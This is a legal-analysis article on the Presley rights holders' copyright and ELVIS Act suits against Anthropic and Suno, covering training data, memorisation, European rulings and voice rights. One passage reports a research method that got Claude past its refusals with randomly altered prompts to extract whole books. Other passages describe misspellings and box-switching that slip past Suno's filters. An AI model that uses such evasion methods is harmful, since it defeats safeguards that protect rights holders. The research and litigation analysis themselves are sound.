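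If the list includes such a book, the plaintiffs can argue that Anthropic infringed by downloading it, whatever it did with the book afterwards. They need more evidence to show that a model learned from it. Many songbooks are scans with the lyrics split into syllables under the notes, and software has to recognise and reassemble the words before they are much use for training. Music Business Worldwide also reports that Anthropic certified, when it settled with the authors, that it had trained no commercially released model on the LibGen files or on those from a second pirate collection, Pirate Library Mirror. If that is right, the pirated books may support a claim for downloading and keeping songs, but they do not explain how lyrics got into Claude.

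The plaintiffs also allege that Anthropic put the lyrics it scraped from the web into a permanent "central library" and trained Claude from it. They borrow the phrase from the authors' case, in which the judge treated keeping pirated books as a separate use from training on them. Anthropic plausibly kept web text too, because a developer that trains several models a year has little reason to collect everything again each time. Storage inventories and deletion logs would show what it kept and for how long. It is much less certain that a court would treat a saved copy of a public web page like a saved pirated book.

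The biggest gap in the public evidence is the lack of proof that the stored text was used to train a particular model. The plaintiffs plead part of their case on information and belief, and Popular AI notes that a song's presence in a dataset does not prove that Anthropic used that text in a given training run. Training logs could prove it, since engineers normally record which files went into a run. Lawyers in the older Concord case may already have much of this material. In an August 2026 motion to have one judge handle the lyric cases, Anthropic (2026) told the court that most of the discovery in Concord had been about how it trains its models, not about individual songs.

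The plaintiffs also allege that each new model contains unauthorised copies. In Round Hill's complaint, Busch gave release dates for the models in a similar claim: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 June 2026), Sonnet 5 (30 June) and Opus 5 (24 July). The dates could matter because copyright owners have three years to sue. Anthropic began collecting text in 2021, and it may argue that the plaintiffs should have noticed sooner. Round Hill has anticipated this by arguing that relevant evidence emerged only recently. Each new act of copying also starts a new three-year period, so a claim over a model from the summer of 2026 would be in time even if a claim over the first Claude were not.

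### Can model weights hold a copy of a song?

US law defines a copy as a material object in which someone has fixed a work "by any method now known or later developed", and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with the aid of a machine. A DVD is therefore a copy of a film, even though nobody can see the film by looking at the disc. In a May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office said that a model's weights may count as a copy of a work if the model has memorised substantial protected expression from it. On that view, the plaintiffs need evidence about particular songs in particular models.

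When a model has memorised a text, it gives each next token a probability close to 100 percent. Almost any model does this for "star" after "Twinkle, twinkle, little", and for nearly every word in the rest of the verse. With an unfamiliar poem, the model spreads the probability over many plausible words, and its continuation soon departs from the original. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise passages that occur more often in the training data.

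Researchers measure memorisation by extraction, which means giving a model the beginning of a passage and checking whether it produces the rest. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested 17 models whose weights anyone can download on 50 books. They cut the books into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the models the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated the probability that the model would produce the next 50 exactly. This standard is strict, because a model that gave each correct token a 90 percent chance would get all 50 right only about once in 200 attempts. A high probability of an exact match therefore cannot be luck.

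Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of completing passages that covered 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure was 0.13 percent. The researchers also got Llama to produce nearly the whole Harry Potter book from its first few words.

Nobody outside Anthropic can run that test on Claude, because the company does not release its weights. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), by Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues, describes a method that needs only a chatbot's answers. The researchers gave four commercial models the opening of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at first declined, so they sent it many randomly altered versions of the request, for example with scrambled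 letters or odd capitals, until one worked. Their best run with Claude recovered 95.8 percent of a book in long, nearly word-for-word stretches. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 76.8 percent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 percent from xAI's Grok 3 without altering the request, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after 4 percent.

This is good evidence that Claude's weights can hold a long text, and a typical 1950s hit has only a couple of hundred words. It is not evidence about any Presley song, and it shows how hard it is to tell from an output where Claude learned the text. If Anthropic's certification is right, Claude must have learned those books from somewhere other than the LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror files, such as copies on the web or the printed books that Anthropic bought and scanned.

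Songs are also harder to test fairly than novels because choruses repeat. The first half of a lyric may contain much of the second half, so a model given the first half could complete the song by repeating the prompt. It would be better to prompt with the title alone, or to score only lines that haven't already appeared.

Even if the plaintiffs show that Claude has memorised a song, people disagree about whether the model therefore contains a copy of it. Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann argue in *The Files Are in the Computer* (2024) that it does, much as a compressed file contains a copy that a person cannot read. AI developers reply that weights record patterns from the training data as a whole, that no separate part of them corresponds to one song, and that the text is created only when someone enters a prompt. This reply has some force when the prompt supplies much of the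 text, but it is much less convincing when a title is enough, because the other words must then come from the model.

#### The rulings in Munich and London

Two European courts reached opposite conclusions on this question in November 2025. On 11 November, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. The case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, including Helene Fischer's hit "Atemlos durch die Nacht". ChatGPT produced the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The judges compared these outputs with the lyrics in the training data and ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex.

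The judges concluded that the models contained the lyrics and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law, even though the information takes the form of probability values. They held that German law's exception for text and data mining covers copying for analysis but not lyrics that a model has memorised. They also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, not the users who typed the prompts. The judgment was open to appeal.

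A week earlier, on 4 November, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith at the High Court in London had largely ruled for Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, against the photo agency Getty Images. Getty had dropped its claim over training because it lacked evidence that anyone had trained the model in Britain. It argued instead that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by making the model available there. The judge accepted that something intangible, like a model, can be an "article" under the statute. But she held that an infringing copy must contain the work or have once contained it, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never did. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

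The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Getty did not argue that the weights stored its photographs, so the London judge had no proof of memorisation, whereas the Munich judges could compare the outputs with the lyrics. Neither ruling binds an American court. The Elvis plaintiffs will prefer the Munich ruling, which was also about lyrics, but they need outputs like GEMA's to use it well.

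### The missing Presley lyrics

The plaintiffs' broadest allegation, and the one they support least, is about Claude's outputs. They write that Claude has from the beginning produced infringing output of "virtually every song from every catalog available on the internet", according to Bot Mutiny's *Elvis Presley Estate Licensor Sues Anthropic Over Songs* (2026), which takes the quotation from the *Guardian*. They also allege that Claude still produces near-copies of their songs despite its guardrails, the filters and training meant to prevent this.

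The complaint apparently contains no example of Claude copying a Presley song. Popular AI notes that the complaint lacks a complete, song-by-song set of outputs, and neither Popular AI nor PayAuthors quotes a Presley lyric that Claude generated.

Popular AI describes only one exchange, a request to remake songs "for a modern audience", and it seems to be about other people's songs. In August, two months before the Elvis suit, Music Business Worldwide quoted such an exchange from Round Hill's complaint. Claude was asked to rewrite three of the songs at issue in that case, then commented that its rewrites were "edging past 'inspired by' into reproducing the copyrighted song". Busch represents both clients and appears to have reused the passage from Round Hill's complaint in the Elvis one, as lawyers often do. The exchange may suggest how Claude handles old songs in general, but it cannot show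 that Claude copied "Don't Be Cruel".

The comment is weak evidence even for Round Hill's songs. Claude generated it in the same way as the rewrites, by predicting plausible text from the conversation so far. It had no access to a record of its training data, and it may not have compared the two sets of lyrics line by line. Chatbots also tend to give the answer a user seems to expect, so a chatbot is more likely to call a rewrite too close when asked whether it is too close than when asked whether it is original. Claude wrote that the rewrites "keep landing" close to the originals, which suggests several earlier attempts. A reader would need the whole conversation to judge the comment.

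Claude also did not apply the two-part legal test for similarity that the "Blurred Lines" jury had to use. The comment is not a considered admission by Anthropic either, because no employee wrote or approved it. The rewrites, printed next to the originals, would be far more useful evidence. The plaintiffs could then use the comment as secondary support, arguing that if Claude can identify a rewrite as too close after producing it, Anthropic had the means to block it.

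In a filing on the case assignments, Round Hill Music (2026) told the court that its complaint includes an example of Claude generating lyrics copied from James Brown's "I Got You (I Feel Good)". Round Hill also draws on hh-rlhf, a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022, before it released Claude to the public. The dataset contains pairs of chatbot answers and records which one a human rater preferred. In one pair, a user had asked for a short story based on the lyrics of the Beatles' "Eleanor Rigby", and the rater preferred an answer containing the story to one that pointed the user to an article on writing from song lyrics.

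Round Hill concludes from one example that Anthropic deliberately trained Claude to infringe. The example is weak support for that claim, because the dataset has about 170,000 pairs and a rater choosing the more helpful answer was probably not thinking about copyright. The example does help show that Anthropic's early models could work with famous lyrics, and that the company had the evidence in its own files.

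### What the plaintiffs could do before discovery

The Elvis plaintiffs can improve on this without waiting for Anthropic's records. Anyone with an account can ask Claude for the lyrics of each of the 274 songs, with web search switched off so it cannot look them up. The tester should leave the lyrics out of the prompts and keep the full prompts and answers, the date and the model version. Songs released after the model's training ended would make a good control, because the model cannot have memorised them. A refusal would not show whether the model had memorised a song, because guardrails can block lyrics that remain in the model's weights.

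Results like these would make the claim about outputs much more concrete and would also support the claim about weights, but they would not show what Anthropic's customers received. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the Concord publishers' claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by its users, because the publishers had not shown that any user had infringed. They amended the complaint with more detail about outputs, and in October 2025 the court let those claims go ahead. Only Anthropic has the logs of other people's prompts and Claude's responses. It also controls the withdrawn versions of Claude, which outsiders can no longer test.

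To obtain those logs, the plaintiffs must first avoid dismissal, and a long list of songs may not be enough. In early November 2026, a judge dismissed music publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over more than 20,000 songs but let the publishers amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

### Anthropic's response

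Anthropic's filings in the Concord case are a better guide to its defense than its short public denial of the Elvis plaintiffs' claims, because the allegations in the two cases are so similar. PayAuthors reports that in Concord, Anthropic argues fair use and also that users, not Anthropic, cause Claude to produce any lyrics.

The argument that users do the copying could hurt the Elvis plaintiffs more than it hurts the Concord publishers. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the California court, holds a company directly liable only if its own conduct caused the copying. Providing a system that a customer uses to copy something is generally not enough. A company can also be liable for its customers' infringement under separate doctrines, which the Concord publishers have pleaded. The Elvis plaintiffs have pleaded only a single count of direct infringement. If a judge decides that a user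 who asks for the words of "Can't Help Falling in Love" is the one who copies them, the part of Count I about outputs fails as pleaded. The claims over collecting, storing and training on the lyrics would be unaffected.

The Munich judges rejected a similar defence because OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the models, and because the prompts were simple. An American judge could find the same reasoning persuasive. The Concord publishers have asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule, without a trial, that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs in training and in Claude's outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). They deny that the lyrics were an incidental by-product and argue that Claude's lyric outputs show why Anthropic copied them, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does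 not need their lyrics* (2026).

At a hearing in late October, the judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. The categories matter. A user may request a song's lyrics by name, ask for a new love song and unknowingly get part of an old one, or ask for a reworded version of a song. The user is easiest to blame in the first case and hardest to blame in the second, while the third raises the same questions about similarity as "Blurred Lines". The Elvis plaintiffs' one known exchange is of the third kind. They can still amend their complaint to add claims over users' infringement, but they would need evidence that someone other than their own investigators got Presley's songs out of Claude.

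## What does the suit against Suno add?

The suit against Suno mainly adds evidence of output. According to Henderson, the Elvis plaintiffs gave the court nearly 50 recorded examples that they say infringe both their copyrights and Presley's likeness. *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (Vermeer, 2026) describes the exhibits as videos of Suno's platform producing songs, and quotes the plaintiffs' claim that there are "hundreds to thousands more like it". *Elvis Presley Enterprises Sues Suno Over Cloned Voice Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (Costa, 2026) names Busch as the lawyer bringing the suit and lists "Can't Help Falling in Love", "Don't Be Cruel" and "All Shook Up" among the compositions at issue.

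The complaint against Suno is 51 pages long, according to The Express Tribune's *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem's publisher sue AI music generator Suno* (2026), compared with 28 pages for the complaint against Anthropic. Hetzscholdt counts five claims. Three resemble those against Anthropic, and the other two concern Presley's identity.

| | Anthropic suit | Suno suit |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 23 October 2026 | 6 November 2026 |
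| Plaintiffs | ABG EPE IP, family trusts, Jason Aberbach and two publishers | Elvis Presley Enterprises, ABG EPE IP, trusts, publishers and individuals |
| Compositions | 274 | 859 (reported) |
| Claims | Direct copyright infringement, circumvention, removal of copyright-management information | The same three, plus the ELVIS Act and Tennessee's common-law right of publicity |
| Output at issue | Text: lyrics and reworded lyrics | Audio: words, tune and a singing voice |
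| Public evidence of output | One exchange, apparently about other people's songs | Nearly 50 recorded examples |

The list of compositions grew because the plaintiffs no longer limited it to songs that Presley recorded. Raleigh Music Publishing, which was already a plaintiff against Anthropic, and the other publishers added more of their catalogues, including "Let's Twist Again", which Kal Mann and Dave Appell wrote for Chubby Checker in 1961. The new list has 859 works, of which 585 are new if all 274 songs from the first suit are included. At the maximum rate, statutory damages for all 859 would come to about $128.9 million.

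Nothing in the copyright claims explains why the first list was shorter. The words of "Let's Twist Again" are as easy to find online as those of "All Shook Up", so the publishers could have sued Anthropic over both. The claims about Presley's voice are irrelevant to the songs he never sang, so the owners of those songs depend entirely on the copyright case.

### Where Suno got its music

Suno has already admitted in court that it trained on tens of millions of recordings. It did so in August 2024, in its answer to a suit that the three major record companies had filed in Massachusetts that year. The recordings included essentially every music file of reasonable quality on the open internet, and presumably some of the companies' own. A collection of that size very likely included Presley's hits.

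The concession is more useful to the owners of a composition than to a record company. Sony must show that Suno copied a particular recording that Sony owns. The owners of "Can't Help Falling in Love" can rely on any recording of the song, such as UB40's 1993 hit version or an amateur's performance on YouTube, because every recording contains the composition. A licence that UB40's record company obtained for its own release would not cover Suno's copying. An obscure film song has fewer recordings, so its owners may need a file list from Suno to show that it copied one.

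The plaintiffs also allege that Suno took protected music from streaming services and other platforms, according to Hetzscholdt. The record companies had similarly accused Suno of "stream-ripping" from YouTube, which means saving as a file what the site offers only for playing. In its 2024 answer, Suno said that it respected paywalls and passwords. In October 2025 it argued that the record companies were confusing "accessing" songs on YouTube with "copying" them, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels' Request to Add Piracy Claim* (2025). Courts have since let claims of this kind go ahead in the record companies' case and in another against Suno, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026). The judges found the allegations plausible as pleaded but have not yet decided whether they are true.

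A supplier's records might help settle that. Busch's firm had sued Suno for another client, Gerencia 360 Music, on 31 August 2026. Gerencia's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) also names Bright Data, which sells tools for collecting data from websites. If Suno used such a company, the supplier may have its own logs of which files it fetched and for whom.

Hetzscholdt also lists allegedly leaked source code among the kinds of evidence now appearing in these cases, but he does not describe its contents. The code for a download program may name the sites it visits and include the steps for getting past a digital lock, and the code for a data-cleaning program may delete song credits. Neither would normally contain a list of songs, however, and having the code does not prove that anyone ran it. The plaintiffs would also have to show that leaked code is genuine and unaltered. It may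 be most useful early in the case, to persuade a judge that their account is plausible and to help them decide which records to demand in discovery.

### Who supplied the words?

A Suno user can type a description of a song, add lyrics or upload audio, according to FindLaw, and paying users can download the results and use them commercially. Any of these inputs may end up in the output. If a user pastes in the words of "Don't Be Cruel" and Suno sings them, the recording proves only that Suno accepted the words, not that the model had learned them. If the user uploads a recording of the song and asks for a new version, the tune came from the user too.

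To assess the plaintiffs' recordings, a court therefore needs the full input for each one. News coverage gives very little of this. Costa describes one type of example, in which someone gave Suno lyrics containing Presley's name and it returned a voice like his. The plaintiffs say this still worked in October 2026. The similarity is between voices, so the example bears on the right of publicity but not on whether Suno copied a composition. For the copyright exhibits, Costa, Henderson and Vermeer don't report who supplied the lyrics, whether anyone uploaded audio, or which bars of the output supposedly match which song.

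Two earlier cases against Suno show why these details matter. One example in the record companies' 2024 suit was Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". *Copyright Laws Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits*, a legal news article, gives the input for that example.

 

The article reports that the companies asked Suno for 1950s rock and roll in the form of a twelve-bar blues, with an energetic male singer, and supplied Berry's lyrics. In their complaint, they printed the resulting melody beside the original and pointed to the refrain, "Go, Johnny, go", where the rhythm and the shape of the tune corresponded. The melody is better evidence than the words or chords because the companies had not supplied it. The words prove nothing, since the lawyers had typed them in, and the chords prove little because a twelve-bar blues has a standard sequence.

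Suno answered that the owners of the composition were not plaintiffs in that case. This was a reasonable objection, because a record company's copyright does not cover the tune. But the Elvis publishers say they own the compositions, so a borrowed tune would directly support their claim.

GEMA, the German society that had sued OpenAI over lyrics, ran a cleaner test in its case against Suno. It entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement, according to the law firm CMS. GEMA argued that the outputs were so similar to the original songs that the model must have memorised them. The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, finding that Suno had infringed by training on the songs in the United States and by storing and reproducing them in Europe, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*. A German decision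 does not bind a judge in California, even where it applies American law, but the Elvis plaintiffs could run the same kind of test.

Suno might also object that a publisher who enters its own lyrics has consented to the copying. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a similar argument in *Olan Mills v. Linn Photo* (1994), in which a photography company had sent an investigator to a shop to have its copyrighted portraits copied. The judges held that hiring him to expose infringement did not authorise the shop's copies. The California court is outside that circuit, so it may follow the decision but does not have to.

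Songs by ordinary users would avoid the argument. Conversations with Claude are private unless a user shares them, whereas many Suno users publish their songs on its website, often with the lyrics and style description. If the "hundreds to thousands" of further examples include songs like these, the plaintiffs can show what customers make, not just what the system can produce for the plaintiffs' own investigators.

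### Why a tune is better evidence than a lyric

An outsider can rarely tell where Claude got the words of a famous song. A song from Suno has more parts to compare, so a tester can supply the lyrics and see whether the model produces the original melody. This is similar to the extraction tests on books, in which a tester supplies an opening passage and sees whether the model continues with the original text.

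A match between melodies is much more convincing when it is long. If each note had only four plausible successors, a four-note figure could continue from its first note in 64 ways, so coincidences would be common. "Theme X" in the "Blurred Lines" case was a figure of this length. A twelve-note phrase could continue in about 4.2 million ways. Real melodies are more predictable than this, because songwriters repeat notes and move by small steps, and the words largely determine the rhythm, but a match across several long phrases would still be very hard to attribute to chance.

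The number of attempts also matters, because Suno produces a different song each time and a tester can generate a thousand and keep the one closest to the original. For a short phrase, that selection alone might produce a match. The plaintiffs' experts would do better to report every attempt and to repeat the test with new lyrics that have the same number of syllables and the same stresses. If the original tune appeared only with the original lyrics, the model would almost certainly have learned the two together.

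Suno's output is even more revealing when it contains material that the user didn't enter. The record companies alleged that Suno had produced songs containing the sung name "Jason Derulo", which the singer uses to open many of his records. A user has little reason to ask for this, and it belongs to particular recordings. The equivalent for a Presley song would be Suno adding the second verse after a tester had typed only the first.

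Vermeer expects the videos to decide the case, because an audible imitation of Presley is harder for Suno to explain away than an argument about how it trained its model. That is probably right for the voice, but the imitation could mislead listeners about the compositions. Anyone who hears something like Presley's voice will think of his records, and may then find the tune more familiar than it is. In the "Blurred Lines" trial, the judge kept Marvin Gaye's record from the jury so that it would compare only what the Gayes owned. Suno could ask for something similar, such as playing each output and the sheet music on piano for comparison.

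"Can't Help Falling in Love" is one of the plaintiffs' more awkward examples because its verse melody comes largely from the French song "Plaisir d'amour". If a tester supplied the English words and Suno returned the verse melody, Suno's contribution would be mostly in the public domain, since most of what the plaintiffs own would have come from the tester. The middle section, beginning "Like a river flows", would be a fairer test because it does not come from the French song. "Don't Be Cruel" and "All Shook Up", both written by Otis Blackwell, do not have this problem.

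### Do Suno's safeguards work?

As safeguards, Suno says it bans prompts that name artists or songs and has outside companies screen uploads. According to Costa, it also said that its product "exists to help people create new, original music".

The October example can be consistent with Suno's claim that it blocks names, because a filter may reject "Elvis Presley" in the box for describing a song but allow it in the box for lyrics. The model receives the text from both boxes, and if Suno trained it on recordings paired with text that mentioned Presley, his name may affect the sound wherever it appears. A more innocent explanation is that the model could have learned the connection from tributes and parodies, since songs that mention Elvis are often performed by singers who imitate him. The plaintiffs could test how much the name itself contributes by changing only "Elvis" to another name.

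Reporters disagree about which of Suno's statements the plaintiffs have called false. According to Costa, they used the words "unequivocally false" for Suno's argument in another case that artists' names in prompts work as shorthand for a genre. That case is a proposed class action by the singer Jason Isbell and other musicians, who accuse Suno of responding to a musician's name with a song, a description and a cover image evoking that person, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*. 송 (2026), in *엘비스 측 “수노 이름 차단은 명백한 허위”…가사에 이름만 넣어도 목소리 복제된다*, reports that the plaintiffs were instead disputing Suno's claim that it blocks names.

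Suno's two positions are somewhat at odds, because a company that blocks artists' names should have little need to explain what the names do. Suno may have been describing different versions of the service, or a system that replaces a name with a general description, such as "rockabilly, deep male voice". Its engineers could settle this by producing the filter's settings from the dates when the plaintiffs made their recordings.

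Screening for audio and lyrics also has limits. Audio screening software usually compares an upload's fingerprint, a compact summary of how the recording's energy varies across frequencies and over time, with those of known recordings. This works well on a copy of Presley's 1957 "All Shook Up", but can miss someone playing the same tune on a piano, because the sound is different. Lyrics are easier to match if the screening company has the song in its database and the user has not disguised the words with odd spellings.

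If the plaintiffs' testers pasted unaltered lyrics and Suno generated songs containing them, the screening failed in the situation it was meant for. If the testers used misspellings to get past the screening, Suno will say that they deliberately bypassed its safeguards and that the recordings do not represent normal use. The recordings could still be good evidence of what the model had memorised.

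The measures in Suno's statement all apply to what users enter. None would catch a memorised tune that the model produced from an ordinary request for a love ballad. To catch one, Suno would have to compare finished songs with existing compositions. This is technically possible, since YouTube already uses melody matching to find cover versions. But a strict setting would also block many songs that only share a common phrase.

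Copyright liability does not depend on intent, so safeguards would not excuse an infringement, but they could greatly affect the damages. Without a finding of wilful infringement, the maximum for 859 works falls from $128.9 million to about $25.8 million. A company that made a serious effort to prevent copying has a better argument for the lower range than one that knew users could get around a filter by moving a name to another box.

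### From 50 recordings to 859 songs

Even if every exhibit matched a different composition, the recordings would cover fewer than six percent of the 859 works in the suit. The share is probably lower, because some examples concern Presley's voice. The plaintiffs will need Suno's training records for the remaining songs, and they will need to prove ownership of all 859. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* puts the statutory damages sought from Suno in this case and the one brought by Eminem's publisher at hundreds of millions of dollars. Reaching that total would require winning on most of the listed songs.

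Training records could prove that Suno copied a song, but Suno argues, as it has in earlier cases, that training is fair use. Whether Suno or the user made the copy in an output is a separate question. According to Hetzscholdt, the publishers plead direct infringement over the datasets, the training and the outputs, so they face the same risk as in the Anthropic case if a judge decides that the user made the copy.

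The risk seems smaller here, at least for melodies. A user who pastes in the lyrics of "All Shook Up" has chosen to copy them, and Suno can plausibly say that its system only followed instructions. But if a user supplies no tune and Suno's model produces Blackwell's melody, the notes came from a system Suno built and recordings it selected, and it is hard to see what the user did to copy them beyond asking for a song.

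## Can the rights holders stop an AI from imitating Presley's voice?

Copyright gives Elvis Presley Enterprises little help against an AI imitation of Presley's voice. It protects works that someone has written down or recorded, and a voice is not a work. The copyrights in Presley's records do not help either, because section 114(b) of the Copyright Act lets anyone imitate a recording. That rule let Taylor Swift re-record her early albums, as *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits* points out, although someone else owned the original recordings.

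State law has partly filled the gap. In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. When she refused, it hired one of her former backing singers and told the singer to sound as much like Midler as she could. The agency had a licence for the song, so there was no copyright claim. But the Ninth Circuit ruled for Midler in 1988, writing that "a voice is as distinctive and personal as a face". She eventually received $400,000, and Tom Waits received $2.5 million over a similar commercial, according to the law firm Phelps Dunbar.

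Midler and Waits were alive when they sued, and both sued under California law over advertisements. Presley died in 1977, and Suno's users mostly make songs, not commercials. The plaintiffs need a law that protects dead performers and covers songs, so they have turned to Tennessee's.

### How Presley's publicity right came to outlive him

Tennessee protects dead celebrities largely because of litigation over Presley. Two days after he died, the company that handled his merchandise gave Factors an exclusive licence to sell it. A Memphis foundation raising money for a bronze statue of Presley gave donors small pewter copies without Factors' permission. In 1977 a federal trial judge in Tennessee sided with Factors, ruling that Presley's right of publicity had passed to his estate.

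The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in 1980. *Why Tennessee’s ELVIS Act Is the King of Artificial Intelligence Protections* (Fowler and Fowler, 2025) sets out the court's reasons. The judges did not see how a court could decide how long such a right should last or whether it was taxable. They compared it to a person's reputation, which libel law does not protect after death. They also doubted that an inheritable right would lead to more or better creative work, because fame is often "fortuitous and fleeting". The comparison with libel is the weakest of these reasons, because an heir who objects to an unlicensed statuette is usually complaining about lost income, and sources of income are commonly inherited.

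The Presley estate then pushed for a statute, and Tennessee's legislature passed the Personal Rights Protection Act in 1984. The act gave every individual a property right in their name, photograph and likeness, but it did not mention voices. It covered people who had already died because it defined an individual as a human being "living or dead", according to Rowe in *The Wonder of Two*.

In 1987 a Tennessee appeals court found a separate basis for the right in the common law, which judges develop case by case. In that case, *Crowell*, one charity using Presley's name sued another with a similar name, and the estate intervened to support the second charity, which had a licence. The court held that a celebrity's right of publicity is property that heirs can inherit. It reasoned that Presley had built a valuable asset, that licences would lose their value if the right ended at his death, and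 that unlicensed use could deceive the public. State courts have the final say on state law, and the Sixth Circuit accepted the result later that year.

Presley lived in Memphis, which also matters. Marilyn Monroe's estate could not control the use of her image because, when she died in 1962, neither of the two states that may have been her legal home, New York and California, recognised that right after death.

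### Which parts of the ELVIS Act fit Suno?

The Tennessee General Assembly added voices to the law in its *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), which took effect on 1 July of that year. The act defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to show that Suno's output contains any part of a Presley record. According to So, their complaint uses the statute's phrase "readily identifiable" to describe the voice in their recordings.

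No court seems to have explained how to apply that phrase. Presley is a hard case because so many performers imitate him, and a listener might take almost any deep, trembling voice over a rockabilly guitar for his. The plaintiffs could commission a survey in which one group hears Suno's vocals, with Presley's name removed from the lyrics, and another hears little-known rockabilly singers of the 1950s. Both groups would be asked who is singing. If the second group named Presley about as often as the first, the first group was probably recognising the genre rather than his voice.

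Speaker-recognition software could support the survey. It converts each recording into a list of numbers, and recordings of the same person produce similar lists. An expert could use it to measure whether Suno's vocals are closer to Presley's than a good impersonator's are. But the statute is about whether a voice is identifiable, so ordinary listeners' reactions would probably matter more than a similarity score.

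The Act creates liability for using a voice in advertising or sales, for making it available to the public, and for providing a tool whose main purpose is to produce it. Press reports on the Suno complaint do not specify which of these the plaintiffs rely on.

The advertising rule, which dates from the 1984 statute, covers anyone who knowingly uses a person's name or voice, without consent, to advertise or sell goods or services. It would cover a Suno commercial sung by a synthetic Presley, but nobody has reported one. The plaintiffs could argue that Suno uses the voice to sell subscriptions, though that argument is weak if Suno never tells customers they can generate it. Federal courts also read the 1984 wording narrowly and refused to apply it to performances, sports broadcasts, websites and creative works, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Tennessee*, a legal reference page.

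The new distribution rule fits Suno best. It covers anyone who "publishes, performs, distributes, transmits, or otherwise makes available to the public" a person's voice, knowing that the use is unauthorised. It requires neither advertising nor deception, so Suno could not protect itself just by labelling its songs as AI-generated. Labelling was central to an earlier dispute over Michael Jackson's 2010 album *Michael*. A fan accused Sony of selling tracks sung by an impersonator as Jackson's own, according to the D.C. Bar's *The Sound of AI*. Sony and the Jackson estate later removed the songs from streaming services and settled.

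Suno can still dispute two parts of the distribution rule. A song that it returns to a single customer may not be available "to the public", although a song that the customer publishes on Suno's website surely is. Suno can also deny that it had the required knowledge. It knows it has no licence from Elvis Presley Enterprises, but its software delivers songs without anyone at the company listening, so it may not know that a particular song sounds like Presley. That argument became weaker once the plaintiffs filed their recorded examples.

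### Is imitating Presley Suno's "primary purpose or function"?

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Tennessee ELVIS Act AI Voice Replica* (2024) describes the Act's tool rule as taking "direct aim at AI platforms". The rule applies to software whose "primary purpose or function" is "the production of a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice, or likeness", and only if the provider knows that the person or their heirs did not authorise it.

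A website that only turned typed words into Presley's singing would fit this description exactly. Suno makes songs in almost any style, presumably most of them in voices that no listener would attribute to a real person. It told investors in 2025 that its users were making about seven million songs a day. Even if the plaintiffs could produce several thousand imitations of Presley, these would be less than 0.1% of one day's output.

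The plaintiffs might focus on part of the service, because the Act also covers an "algorithm" or a "tool". This would be a strong argument if discovery turned up a component made for Presley, such as a stored voice profile or an add-on model trained only on his records. But if Suno uses one large model, the same weights produce Presley's voice and everyone else's, so it is hard to say that producing his voice is their primary function.

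The rights holders could also emphasise the word "function", since what the software does is separate from what Suno's engineers intended. They could argue that its function is whatever it does when a user includes Presley's name. That reading would make "primary" almost meaningless, because any general tool would have thousands of primary functions, depending on what people typed.

The wording is more troublesome for a service that clones a thousand singers on request. Read literally, it might exempt that service, because copying one "particular" singer is not its main purpose, while a website that cloned only Presley would be liable. Legislators can hardly have wanted that result, and a judge could avoid it by reading the phrase to mean whichever person the user selects. That reading would cover services that exist to copy real people, but not a song generator that does so occasionally.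 Unless discovery shows that Suno built something specifically to imitate singers, the tool claim looks weak, and the distribution rule is the better basis for the case.

### Exemptions, remedies and duration

The Act exempts some uses, including news, criticism, parody, and "fleeting or incidental" uses. It calls these "fair use", but they are separate from the copyright defence of that name. They apply only to the extent that the First Amendment already protects the use, so they may add little to that protection. A user's parody of Presley that imitates his voice might qualify, but a new love ballad in that voice would not obviously fit any category. Another exemption lets filmmakers portray real people, but it covers only audiovisual works, and Suno's main product is audio.

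Elvis Presley Enterprises has to prove that Presley's right passed to it, just as the publishers have to prove they own their songs. The Act also lets a record company enforce the right if it has an exclusive contract with the artist. Sony, which now owns RCA, might therefore have a claim over Presley's voice, though it is not known to have joined the suit.

Presley's right could last indefinitely. It was guaranteed for ten years after his death, until 1987, and since then it ends only if two years pass without commercial use. Since 2024, "use" has included the commercial availability of a recording in which the person's voice is readily identifiable, so continued sales of "Hound Dog" would be enough to preserve the right. In California, protection lasts for 70 years after death.

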